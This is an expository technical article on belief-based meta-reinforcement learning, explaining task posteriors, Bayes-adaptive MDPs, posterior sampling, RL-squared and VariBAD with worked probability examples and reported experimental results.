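# Belief-based meta-reinforcement learning: task posteriors and generalisation to unseen tasks

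## Acting when the task is unknown

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. An agent normally learns one task at a time, and learning is slow. Starting from scratch, it may need hundreds of thousands of steps to learn to reach one fixed spot on a plane, and if the spot moves, it has to relearn much of this. In meta-reinforcement learning, researchers do the long training once, in advance, on many related tasks, so that the agent can adapt to a new task from the same family within a few attempts.

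Some of these agents adapt without any change to their network weights. They store what they learn about the new task in a memory, which comes to work as a belief, a running estimate of which task the agent is in. The belief starts broad, because at first the task could be any of many, and narrows as observations rule tasks out. Narrowing is useful when the belief settles on the right task, but it is less clear whether it helps on a task the agent never trained on, since the belief can also settle on a wrong one. Probability theory specifies exactly what the ideal belief is and how an ideal agent would use it. Trained agents approximate that ideal, some much more closely than others.

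### Tasks and families of tasks

The usual formal model of a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a tuple $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, P_0, R, \gamma, T)$. At each step the agent is in a state $s \in \mathcal{S}$ and picks an action $a \in \mathcal{A}$. The dynamics $P(s' \mid s, a)$ give the probability of each next state $s'$, and the reward function $R(s, a)$ gives a numerical reward $r$. An episode begins in a state drawn from $P_0$ and lasts $T$ steps. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so an agent that knows the task gains nothing by remembering earlier states and actions.

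A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its quality is its expected return, where the return is the sum of the rewards in an episode with later ones counting for less:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t, \qquad 0 \le \gamma \le 1.$$

Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) use a racing game as their example in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*. The actions are steering, speed and braking, the state includes the car's speed and the view of the track, and the reward is 1 at the finish and 0 otherwise. The discount factor $\gamma$ gives the agent an incentive to finish quickly. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted reward is about 0.61 for finishing at step 50 and about 0.37 for finishing at step 100.

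Now suppose the track's slipperiness varies from race to race. Each degree of slipperiness changes the dynamics a little and so defines a different MDP, while the states, actions and goal stay the same. A probability distribution $p(M)$ over such a family of MDPs is called a task distribution. Meta-training draws a task from it, lets the agent act in that task for a trial of one or more episodes, and adjusts the agent's weights to increase the return over whole trials. The agent never receives the slipperiness as an input, so it has to infer it while racing, from how the car behaves in the first few corners.

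How much an agent should explore to identify its task depends on which episodes count towards its performance. Beck and colleagues describe a robot cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. If the first few episodes don't count, the robot should search every drawer before it cooks anything. If all episodes count, it does better to look for the utensils while the water boils, and perhaps to settle for a worse pan.

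### From prior to posterior

Write $w$ for the unknown task. Before any observation the agent has a prior $p(w)$, the probability of each task; in meta-reinforcement learning the natural prior is the task distribution itself. The likelihood $p(\tau \mid w)$ is the probability of the observations $\tau$ if $w$ were the true task. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the probability of each task given what the agent has seen:

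$$p(w \mid \tau) = \frac{p(\tau \mid w)\, p(w)}{\sum_{w'} p(\tau \mid w')\, p(w')}.$$

In a small example, the goal is at A, B, C or D, each with prior probability 0.25. A beacon's reading is the true goal with probability 0.7 and each of the other three with probability 0.1, and readings are independent given the goal. If the first reading is A, multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.175 for A and 0.025 for each other goal. These products sum to 0.25, and dividing by that sum gives a posterior of 0.7 for A and 0.1 for each other goal. This posterior becomes the prior for the next reading. If that reading is also A, the products are 0.49 for A and 0.01 for each other goal, so the probability of A rises to 0.49/0.52, or about 0.94.

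Entropy measures how spread out such a distribution is:

$$H(b) = -\sum_w b(w) \log_2 b(w).$$

The entropy of the task posterior is zero when one task has all the probability and highest when all tasks are equally likely. For four equally likely goals, it is 2 bits.

| Readings so far | Probability of A | Probability of each other goal | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 bits |
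| "A" | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.36 bits |
| "A", "A" | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.41 bits |

For a belief over separate tasks, "concentration" means this fall in entropy. For a continuous quantity such as slipperiness, it means a fall in variance. Evidence concentrates an exact posterior on average, but not necessarily at every step. If the second reading had been "B", A and B would each have had a probability of about 0.44, and the entropy would have risen from 1.36 to 1.54 bits.

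A second quantity, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, compares two distributions over the same tasks:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_w q(w) \log_2 \frac{q(w)}{p(w)}.$$

The divergence is zero when $q$ and $p$ agree and positive otherwise. It is 0.64 bits from the prior to the first posterior and 0.27 bits from the first posterior to the second, so the second reading moved the belief less than the first. The order of the arguments affects the result, and swapping the two posteriors gives 0.41 bits. The divergence is infinite if $q$ gives nonzero probability to a task that $p$ rules out. Researchers use it to train beliefs and to measure how far a learned belief is from the true posterior.

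In a full MDP the evidence is a whole trajectory of states, actions and rewards. Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference*, write the posterior as the prior times one factor per step:

$$p(w \mid \tau_{0:t}) \propto p(w)\, p_0(x_0 \mid w) \prod_{t'=0}^{t-1} P(r_{t'}, x_{t'+1} \mid x_{t'}, a_{t'}, w),$$

where $x$ is the state. The policy that chose the actions does not appear. An agent that cannot see $w$ picks its actions from the history alone, so the probability of those choices is the same under every task and cancels. Two agents with the same trajectory should therefore hold the same posterior, whatever their reasons for acting as they did. A practical consequence is that a network can learn to estimate the posterior from old data which earlier policies collected.

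### Adding the posterior to the state

An agent that does not know its task can no longer choose well from the state alone, because the right move in a given cell depends on where the goal is. It needs its history. Histories grow without limit, but in this setting the posterior is a sufficient statistic: the state and the posterior together hold everything in the history that bears on the best action. The Bayes-adaptive MDP builds on that fact. Its states are pairs $(s, b)$ of an ordinary state and a posterior $b$, which the literature calls hyper-states, and its transitions are

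$$P^+(s', b' \mid s, b, a) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim b}\big[P_w(s' \mid s, a)\big]\; \delta\big(b' = U(b, s, a, r, s')\big).$$

The first factor averages the dynamics over all the tasks still in play, each weighted by its probability. The second leaves no freedom: once the next state and reward are in, Bayes' rule $U$ fixes the new posterior exactly. The reward is an average of the same sort,

$$R^+(s, b, a) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim b}\big[R_w(s, a)\big].$$

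(Beck and colleagues take this average under the belief before the step, as here, while Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, take it under the belief after the step. The expected return comes out the same, because the updated beliefs, averaged over everything the agent might observe, give back the current one.)

After one reading of "A" from the beacon, the agent asks for another. The chance of a second "A" is $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.52$, and the chance of each other letter is 0.16. The Bayes-adaptive MDP therefore has four successor states. In one, reached with probability 0.52, the agent's belief in A rises to 0.94. In each of the other three, reached with probability 0.16 each, A and the letter just read are equally likely. The agent can compute all this before it asks. The Bayes-adaptive MDP thus turns a problem with unknown dynamics into a larger one with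 known dynamics, which ordinary planning methods could solve in principle.

The policy with the highest expected return in this larger problem is the Bayes-optimal policy. It gathers information only when doing so raises the expected return. Suppose the agent gets one attempt at the goal, with a reward of 1 if it chooses correctly. Going to A after the first reading succeeds with probability 0.7. If only one more reading is available, taking it doesn't improve this chance, even if there is no penalty for doing so. If the second reading agrees with the first, A is still the best choice, and if it disagrees, A is still at least as good as any other. The overall chance of success therefore stays at 0.7, although the expected entropy drops from 1.36 to about 0.95 bits. With two more readings available, the chance rises to about 0.83, because a third reading can break a tie. An agent that looked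 only one reading ahead would have no reason to take another. A Bayes-optimal agent takes a second reading if the penalty for each reading is small enough, and goes straight to A if that reading agrees with the first.

Even this policy usually earns a lower return than one that knows the task from the start. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) notes that the informed policy's return is an upper bound, and that the two returns can be equal, for instance when the prior puts all its weight on the true task.

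### Why nobody solves it exactly

The optimal value of a hyper-state obeys the same kind of equation as in any MDP, the Bellman equation:

$$V^*(s, b) = \max_a \Big[ R^+(s, b, a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s', b'}\, V^*(s', b') \Big].$$

The difficulty is the number of hyper-states, which can grow exponentially with time. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2016) covers the case where the states are few and discrete and only the dynamics are unknown. The posterior then reduces to a table of counts, with one entry for each combination of state, action and next state. The estimated probability of a transition is its count divided by the total for that state and action, and each observed transition adds 1 to one entry. This update is simple, but if every state can follow every other, each step multiplies the number of possible tables by the number of states. The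 survey gives $|\mathcal{S}|^t$ reachable hyper-states after $t$ steps, which is about 95 trillion for five states and twenty steps.

Zintgraf and colleagues list three difficulties with larger problems. First, the designer usually does not know what form the true rewards and dynamics take, so the agent has no table of counts to keep. Second, the Bayesian update is often intractable because it requires a sum or integral over all tasks. Third, even an agent with the right posterior would still face the planning problem above.

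Exact solutions exist for some bandit problems, in which the agent chooses repeatedly among a few options, or arms, with unknown payoffs and no state to keep track of. For other problems, researchers used approximations. One method in the 2016 survey restricts the policy to a small number of memory states, and was feasible only in small domains. Another plans only from a sample of hyper-states, and was tested in small simulations. *VariBASed* (2026) still describes solving the problem exactly as intractable for most interesting cases.

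### Searching a grid for a hidden goal

In posterior sampling, also known as Thompson sampling, the agent draws one task from its posterior and works out the best policy for that task as if it were certainly the true one. It follows that policy for a while, typically an episode, then updates the posterior and draws again. Each round requires solving only an ordinary MDP, so the agent never has to plan over beliefs. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) describes this as the method the field converged on after the exact problem proved intractable.

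Zintgraf and colleagues illustrate the shortcut's drawback on a five-by-five grid. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner, and the goal is hidden in another cell that is not right around the start. The agent earns 1 for each step on the goal and loses 0.1 for each step elsewhere. After 15 steps it returns to the corner, and the goal stays where it was. The exact posterior is easy to track. Until the agent finds the goal, each of the $n$ unsearched candidate cells has probability $1/n$, and each searched cell has probability zero.

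A Bayes-optimal agent sweeps through the candidate cells along a path that wastes few steps, and once it has found the goal it stays there, returning directly in later episodes. A posterior-sampling agent picks one candidate, takes the shortest route to it, finds nothing, and picks another, which may well lie on the far side of the grid, so that it crosses cells it has already cleared. Averaged over all goal positions, the Bayes-optimal agent performs as well as one that knows the goal from the second episode on. Posterior sampling needs six. (The trained VariBAD agent comes close to the Bayes-optimal curve.)

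Both searchers hold the same posterior and update it by the same rule. They differ only in how they act on it, so when an agent with a good belief performs badly, the cause may be how it uses that belief. Humplik and colleagues found the same pattern outside the grid, in a task where the agent looks for a target on a semicircle. Their agent, which acts on its whole belief, covered as much of the arc as it could in each episode and skipped the parts it had already covered. PEARL, a meta-reinforcement-learning method that explores by posterior sampling, tried a single point per episode until it hit the target.

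Posterior sampling can be worse than inefficient, because it can miss a source of information entirely. If the beacon is a few steps off the direct route to any goal, visiting it only delays an agent that already knows the goal. No policy that is optimal for a sampled task includes the detour, so a posterior-sampling agent never visits the beacon. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues note more generally that the method cannot deliberately choose an action whose only benefit is information.

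Still, posterior sampling has guarantees, especially in bandits. The 2016 survey reports a proof that with two arms it picks the worse one, on average, at most twice as often as the best possible policy does. The survey also reports a bound by Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy on regret, the reward an agent loses compared with one that knew the best arm from the start. For $K$ arms and $T$ choices, the expected regret is at most $\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} H K T}$, where $H$ is the entropy of the prior over which arm is best (here with natural logarithms). This is about as direct a link between the prior's concentration and performance as the theory offers. With four arms, a prior of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 instead of equal chances lowers the bound by about 18 per cent. But the expectation is over problems drawn from that same prior, so the guarantee for a narrow prior applies only if the prior is right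 about how often each arm is best.

### Two kinds of unseen task

A task the agent never trained on can be either held-out or out-of-range. A held-out task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks but was not among those drawn. Humplik and colleagues, for example, trained on 100 tasks in most of their environments and evaluated on 1,000 others. An out-of-range task is of a kind that has zero probability under the training distribution. If the training tracks ranged from dry to damp, another damp track would be held-out and sheet ice would be out-of-range.

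*Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly distinguishes interpolation, where test values fall within the range of the training values, from extrapolation, where they fall outside it. It also allows for mixtures, such as a car that meets a familiar degree of slipperiness together with a weight far above any in training. If the whole test had a single label, it would be unclear which of the two factors caused poor performance.

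An ideal agent whose prior is the task distribution can treat a held-out task like any other, because its prior already includes that task. A learned belief can be less reliable even here, because the network saw only a finite sample of tasks and may have fitted their peculiarities. On an out-of-range task, even the ideal agent fails to identify the truth. The posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, so a task with zero prior probability stays at zero whatever the evidence. The probability goes instead to the familiar tasks that explain the observations least badly, and it can concentrate on one of them.

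Researchers often summarise performance on unseen tasks with the generalisation gap, which *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines as the expected return on the training tasks minus the expected return on the test tasks. The gap needs to be read alongside the returns themselves, because an agent that does equally badly on both sets of tasks has a gap of zero.

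### Sharpening with and without evidence

A belief can become more concentrated because the agent has learned something, as with the second reading of the beacon. It can also become more concentrated without new evidence, for example when the probabilities are rescaled or a training objective favours narrow distributions. Both count as sharpening, and both can produce the same probabilities. Squaring each probability after the first reading and rescaling them to add up to one puts 0.94 on A, just as a second reading of "A" does, but over many trials A would still be the goal only 70 per cent of the time.

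The entropy is 0.41 bits in both cases, but they differ in calibration, which is how closely the probability the agent assigns to a task matches how often that task is the true one. An exact posterior is calibrated when tasks are drawn from the prior, and squaring it makes it miscalibrated. A learned belief may be too broad, however, and then some sharpening without new evidence would make it more accurate. Humplik and colleagues expected their belief network to be too broad when the task description has several components, because it treats the components as independent and so overstates the uncertainty.

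## RL-squared: a belief held in a recurrent network's memory

RL-squared trains an agent to act as if it had a belief about its task, although its designers never write down a prior, a likelihood or Bayes' rule. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, developed it independently at almost the same time. The name refers to two layers of reinforcement learning. A slow, ordinary algorithm trains the weights of a network, and the trained network then works as a fast learning algorithm. Hoppmann and Scholz call it the first landmark among memory-based meta-learners, and researchers still use it as a baseline.

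### The algorithm

The agent is a recurrent neural network, which has a memory that it updates at every step. The memory is a list of numbers called the hidden state (256 of them in Duan and colleagues' experiments). At each step the network receives the current state $s_t$, its last action $a_{t-1}$, the last reward $r_{t-1}$ and a flag $d_{t-1}$, which is 1 if the last step ended an episode and 0 otherwise. It combines these with the old hidden state $m_{t-1}$ and chooses an action from the result:

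$$m_t = f_\theta(m_{t-1}, s_t, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}, d_{t-1}), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid m_t),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights.

The network receives inputs besides $s_t$ because the evidence about the task lies in which action led to which state and reward. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward input, their agents did no better than chance on any of the bandit tasks. The flag lets the network distinguish a return to the start at the end of an episode from a jump caused by its own action.

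The hidden state carries over between episodes within a trial, and the agent resets it only when a new trial begins with a new task. Because the outer training counts the reward from the whole trial, a long search in the first episode gets credit for the shorter routes it allows in later ones.

```
initialise the weights θ
repeat until training ends:
    for each trial in the batch:
        draw a task from the task distribution
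        m ← initial memory               # reset once per trial
        a, r, d ← placeholder values
        for each episode in the trial:
            s ← start state              # m carries over
            repeat until the episode ends:
                m ← f_θ(m, s, a, r, d)
                draw a from π_θ(· | m)
                take action a; observe r, d and the new s
    change θ to raise the average discounted reward per trial
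```

For the last line, Duan and colleagues used trust region policy optimisation, which limits how much a single update can change the policy. Wang and colleagues used an actor-critic method, in which the network also estimates the future return and training compares the actual rewards with that estimate. On a new task the trained agent runs only the inner loops, so $m$ holds whatever it learns on that task.

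### How the posterior gets in

No line of the pseudocode computes a posterior. According to *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019), the posterior enters through the statistics of the training data.

Suppose the agent trains on the earlier beacon example, with four possible goals and two readings in every trial. Over 10,000 trials, the first reading will be "A" in about 2,500, and the goal will be at A in about 1,750 of those, or 70 per cent. Both readings will be "A" in about 1,300 trials, with the goal at A in about 1,225 of them, or 94 per cent. These percentages match those from Bayes' rule, but here they are frequencies in the data.

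The network never sees the goal, so it has to treat those 1,300 trials alike. Its average return from taking action $a$ after a history $\tau$ is then

$$Q^\pi(\tau, a) = \sum_w p(w \mid \tau)\, Q^\pi_w(\tau, a),$$

where $Q^\pi_w$ is the expected return for the rest of the trial if the task is $w$. The posterior supplies the weights in this average. Training makes actions with a higher average return more likely, and so moves the policy towards whatever is best under the posterior.

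The changing policy complicates training because the data depend on it. In Ortega and colleagues' method, the network estimates the action values $Q^\pi$, and the agent starts by acting at random and gradually shifts to the actions with the highest estimates. The agent ends up with the Bayes-optimal policy for the training distribution if the network can represent that policy and training finds it, which Ortega and colleagues call a very strong assumption.

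An agent that reaches this optimum must have a memory that is a sufficient statistic for control. That is, if two histories call for different behaviour, now or later, they must leave the memory in different states. Ortega and colleagues' simplest example is a network that predicts the tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely beforehand. After $n_H$ heads and $n_T$ tails, the probability of heads on the next toss is

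$$\frac{n_H + 1}{n_H + n_T + 2}.$$

The network needs to remember only the numbers of heads and tails, not their order, so a head followed by a tail should leave the same memory as a tail followed by a head. Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on sequences of ten tosses and plotted its memory states in two dimensions. The states formed a lattice much like the one you would get by plotting the number of heads against the number of tails.

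Bhatia, Nashed and Zilberstein (2023) similarly show in *RL³* that, for bandits whose arms pay either 1 or 0, each arm's estimated payoff and pull count are enough for Bayes-optimal play. They also trained a network with no memory on only these numbers. With five arms, it earned 391.8 over 500 pulls, against 392.1 for a version of RL-squared with access to the full history. Over 100 pulls, it earned 75.2 against 76.9.

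To test whether a trained memory works as a belief, Alver and Precup (2021), in *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, compared RL-squared with an agent whose memory they wiped after every episode but which they told the task from the second episode on. In a bandit where only one of two arms pays, both agents guessed on the first of ten pulls and then chose correctly, for an average reward of 9.5. In a corridor with the goal at one end or the other, both searched in the first episode and went straight to the goal in the second. Alver and Precup conclude that RL-squared carries a belief about the task from one episode to the next. But in both environments a single episode settles which task it is, so the result shows that the memory stores which task it is, but not whether it can store an intermediate probability, such as 70 per cent. A harder test needs tasks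 that stay uncertain for longer. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, used bandit and prediction problems of this kind and found that trained agents behave and compute much like Bayes-optimal ones.

### What the memory can leave out

The return depends on the posterior only through the agent's actions. If two posteriors call for the same actions from now on, confusing them loses no reward, and training gives the network no reason to keep them apart. Take four equally likely tasks with two levers and a lamp that lights up after every pull:

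| Task | Left lever pays | Right lever pays | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | red |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | blue |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | red |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | red |

The best first move is to pull the left lever, which gives an average reward of 1, compared with 0.25 for the right lever. The reward and the lamp then identify the task, so the exact posterior puts all its probability on one of the four tasks. But in tasks 1, 2 and 3 the agent should always keep pulling the left lever. After the first pull, an agent whose memory has only two states, "left" and "right", therefore gets as much reward as one whose memory records the task.

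In *Bridging State and History Representations*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) prove in general that a memory sufficient to predict rewards and observations, which they identify with a belief, is also sufficient to give the value of every action. A memory sufficient to give the value of every action is also sufficient to pick the best one. The reverse need not hold in either case. In the lever example, prediction requires four memory states after the first pull. Action values require three, because tasks 1 and 2 have the same values, and choosing the best lever requires two.

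How much the network has to remember therefore depends on what its memory feeds. In Wang and colleagues' design, the same memory feeds both the policy and the estimate of future return, so it has to distinguish task 3, where each pull is worth 2, from task 1. Duan and colleagues used separate networks for the policy and the estimate in their bandits and small MDPs, though not in their mazes. With separate networks, the policy's memory could treat the two tasks as the same. Training doesn't reward the agent for remembering the lamp in either design.

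The network may keep the lamp's colour in memory even if the training tasks don't require it. Ortega and colleagues point out that training does not force the memory to be minimal, and that two runs from different random starting weights can end up with different memory states. So an agent that plays perfectly may have kept the whole posterior or only a small part of it, and its behaviour on the training tasks won't show which. The difference would show in its behaviour if the rules changed so that the right lever gave a reward whenever the lamp was blue, because an agent that had dropped the colour from its memory would lack the information it needed.

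### In what sense the memory is a point estimate

Researchers often describe the hidden state as a point estimate of the task. The description comes from comparing RL-squared with agents that have an explicit belief $q_t(z)$, a probability distribution over a latent task variable $z$, the short learned vector that stands for the task. de Vries, He and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Laplace Variational Recurrent Networks*, derive a training objective for such agents. Without a further penalty on changes to the policy, its practical form is roughly

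$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_t(z) \,\|\, q_{t-1}(z)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the reward, and the second is a penalty of strength $\beta$ for changing the belief. If $q_t$ puts all of its probability on the single vector $z = m_t$ and we drop the penalties, the objective becomes that of RL-squared.

The hidden state is a single point in a space of memories, but it can represent a broad distribution over tasks, so the agent can still be uncertain of its task. In the coin example, the probability of heads on the next toss is 0.5 both after one head and one tail and after 50 of each. The posterior variance of the coin's bias, however, is 0.05 in the first case and about 0.002 in the second. If the next toss is a head, the probability of another should rise to 0.6 in the first case but only to 0.505 in the second. A network that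 predicts well has to distinguish the two cases, so its memory carries information about how concentrated the posterior is.

What RL-squared lacks is a variance that anyone can read off. Any information about uncertainty is mixed into the hidden state in a code that nobody designed. de Vries and colleagues mention two uses for an explicit measure: noticing that the agent has met an unfamiliar kind of task, which would let a person step in, and steering exploration towards what is still uncertain. The missing penalty matters too, since only a loss of reward now discourages the memory from changing sharply on thin evidence. (When de Vries and colleagues fitted distributions to memories that they had already trained, these turned out to be overconfident.)

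An agent that maximises expected return would not be cautious even if its memory recorded the variance perfectly. If one arm always pays 1, and another is equally likely to be an arm that always pays 0 or one that always pays 2, the agent has no preference between them on the last pull. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes such agents as neutral towards both risk and ambiguity, and proposes changes to meta-training that make them sensitive to both.

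However, explicit distributions can make an agent harder to train. In de Vries and colleagues' bandit and grid experiments, the plain recurrent network trained fastest and had strong returns with the least noise. They suggest that it benefits from having no sampling noise and from not using capacity to model a complicated posterior.

### The experiments of 2016

The original experiments tested directly whether ordinary reinforcement learning could find near-Bayes-optimal behaviour, though they are now mainly of historical interest. Duan and colleagues began with bandits. Each arm gave a reward of 1 with a fixed probability and 0 otherwise, and they drew each arm's probability uniformly between 0 and 1. They compared RL-squared with several hand-designed methods, including Thompson sampling and the Gittins index, which is Bayes-optimal when play goes on forever and later rewards count for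 less. Both of these methods received the true prior. The table shows the total reward, averaged over 1,000 new bandits, for five of the nine settings.

| Pulls | Arms | Random | Thompson sampling | Gittins index | RL-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 50 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 500 | 5 | 249.8 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
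| 500 | 50 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

RL-squared matched or slightly beat the Gittins index in short trials, which is possible because it trained for the exact number of pulls in the trial. It fell clearly behind with 50 arms and 500 pulls. Duan and colleagues then trained the same network to copy the choices of the Gittins method, and it performed as well as that method. The network could therefore hold the necessary statistics, but the outer training had failed to find them. The discount factor of 0.99 may have contributed, since it reduces a reward 200 pulls ahead to 13 per cent of its value and so makes a long search among 50 arms seem less worthwhile than it is.

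The second set of tasks consisted of random MDPs with ten states, five actions and episodes of ten steps. Over ten episodes, RL-squared earned 156.2, while the best hand-designed method earned 150.2 and posterior sampling 138.1. Ten episodes provide only 100 steps of experience, far too few to estimate the average reward and transition probabilities for all 50 state-action pairs. Duan and colleagues think that RL-squared did well because it stopped exploring sooner. Over 100 episodes, RL-squared fell behind, earning 1,913.7, while posterior sampling earned 1,939.5 and the best method, an optimistic variant of posterior sampling, earned 1,973.9.

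In the third experiment, the agent saw only images from inside a maze and had to find a target. Duan and colleagues trained it on 1,000 five-by-five mazes, with two episodes in each, and tested it on 1,000 others. Successful routes took 52.4 steps on average in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, so the agent was using what it had found out in the first. But in about 8 per cent of the mazes the second route was longer, and occasionally the agent forgot where the target was and searched again. An exact posterior would retain the target's location once the agent had found it. In nine-by-nine mazes, a size it had not trained on, the second route was longer in about 29 per cent of cases. These figures come from the best training run, and results varied greatly with the initial weights.

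Wang and colleagues were more interested in families of tasks whose structure the agent could exploit. In one experiment there were eleven arms and only five pulls. One of the first ten arms paid 5 and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh paid between 0.1 and 1, and the amount revealed which arm paid 5. Pulling the eleventh arm first and then the good one four times earns 20.55 on average, while trying the first ten arms one by one earns 11. The trained agent pulled the eleventh arm first. Thompson sampling never did, even with the true prior, because it only pulls arms that are best in some possible task, and the eleventh arm is never the best.

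In another experiment, the arms' payoff probabilities changed during the trial, slowly in some trials and quickly in others. The agent gave more weight to recent rewards in the fast-changing trials, although only its rewards indicated which kind of trial it was in. It had lower regret than a version of Thompson sampling that assumed one fixed rate of change.

Wang and colleagues also adapted a classic experiment on monkeys. In their version, the agent repeatedly chooses between two unfamiliar pictures, only one of which brings a reward. After training, it picked the right picture every time from the second choice on, even with pictures it had never seen. Success again depended on the random start. With the best settings, 43 per cent of runs with a two-layer memory reached top performance, compared with 26 per cent of runs with a single layer. The structure an agent learns to exploit can also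 mislead it. Agents trained on pairs of arms with linked payoffs did worse when the payoffs were independent.

The weakness over long trials also appears with newer networks. Bhatia and colleagues repeated the random-MDP experiment with a transformer, which can look back over the recorded history instead of compressing it into a hidden state. In trials of up to 500 steps, this version of RL-squared did about as well as one that also received running estimates of the action values. In longer trials, the version with the estimates kept improving relative to an agent that knew the task, while plain RL-squared got worse.

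## VariBAD: a belief trained as an explicit distribution

RL-squared trains its memory only through reward, and the memory doesn't give an explicit variance. VariBAD, short for variational Bayes-adaptive deep reinforcement learning, adds a prediction loss. The agent turns its memory into a probability distribution over a latent task variable, and a second network predicts the rewards of the whole trial from samples of that distribution. Without this second network and its loss, VariBAD reduces to RL-squared. Zintgraf and colleagues introduced the method in 2019 and published a longer journal version in 2021, which contains most of the experiments on the role of each part.

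### One time step

Suppose the agent is twelve steps into a trial on the five-by-five grid and has not found the goal. It has just moved to a new cell and received a reward of −0.1.

The encoder, a recurrent network much like the one in RL-squared, combines its old memory with the new state, the last action and the last reward. From the new memory it computes a vector of means $\mu_t$ and a vector of variances $\sigma_t^2$, with five entries each. Together they define the belief, a Gaussian over the latent task variable $z$:

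$$m_t = f_\phi(m_{t-1}, s_t, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}), \qquad q_t(z) = \mathcal{N}\big(z;\, \mu_t, \mathrm{diag}(\sigma_t^2)\big).$$

"Diag" means the five components vary independently, so the belief cannot represent a correlation between them. At the start of a trial, every component has mean 0 and variance 1.

The policy then receives the state together with both vectors and picks the next action:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\psi(\cdot \mid s_t, \mu_t, \sigma_t^2).$$

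VariBAD's policy gets the whole belief, whereas PEARL's gets one sample from its belief. Since the variance is an input, VariBAD's policy can learn to search while the variance is high and stop when it drops. But in *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (You and Kurniawati, 2025), training became highly unstable when the policy was given the covariances of the belief, so that policy gets only the means.

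On a new task nothing else happens: the agent runs the encoder and the policy at each step and changes no weights. The third network, the decoder, works only during training. It receives a sample $z = \mu_t + \sigma_t \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise, along with states and actions from the trial, and predicts what followed:

$$p_\theta(r_i \mid s_i, a_i, s_{i+1}, z), \qquad p_\theta(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i, z).$$

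All tasks share the same decoder weights, so any information that distinguishes them has to come through $z$. On the grid, the decoder has 25 outputs, one per cell, each giving the probability of a reward there. The encoder never receives the goal's position, even in training.

Zintgraf and colleagues mostly switched off next-state prediction in their experiments and kept only reward prediction. They did so even for a simulated walker whose tasks differ in their physics, because the agent performed better that way. The resulting belief is about rewards and includes the physics only so far as it affects them. In the earlier example with two levers and a lamp, such a belief would distinguish task 3 from task 1 because their rewards differ, but it would not need to record the lamp's colour.

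### The evidence lower bound

Training should make the model give a high probability to the trials that actually occurred. Let $\tau$ be all the states and rewards of a complete trial, given the actions. (The actions themselves are left to the policy, which is not part of the task.) The probability of the trial is an average over every possible $z$:

$$p_\theta(\tau) = \int p_\theta(\tau \mid z)\, p(z)\, dz.$$

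With a neural network inside it, this integral has no closed form. The way round it is to multiply and divide by the belief $q_t(z)$, which turns the integral into an average over samples from the belief, and then to move the logarithm inside the average:

$$\log p_\theta(\tau) = \log \mathbb{E}_{q_t}\!\left[\frac{p_\theta(\tau \mid z)\, p(z)}{q_t(z)}\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{q_t}\big[\log p_\theta(\tau \mid z) + \log p(z) - \log q_t(z)\big].$$

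The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. The last two terms on the right make up a negative KL divergence, which gives

$$\mathrm{ELBO}_t = \mathbb{E}_{q_t}\big[\log p_\theta(\tau \mid z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_t(z) \,\|\, p(z)\big).$$

This is the evidence lower bound (ELBO), where "evidence" is the statistical name for $\log p_\theta(\tau)$. The first term measures how well samples from the belief predict the trial. It is a sum with one entry for each reward and each transition. For a decoder trained on squared error, as in the locomotion experiments, each entry is a negative squared error, up to scaling and a constant. The KL term penalises moving the belief away from the prior.

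The bound falls short of the true value by exactly $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t(z) \,\|\, p_\theta(z \mid \tau))$, so raising it with the decoder held fixed moves the belief towards the posterior given the complete trial. But at step $t$ the encoder has received only the first $t$ steps, so its best possible output is a belief that scores well on average over all the ways the trial might continue. That belief is not quite the task posterior at step $t$, and the difference affects what its variance means.

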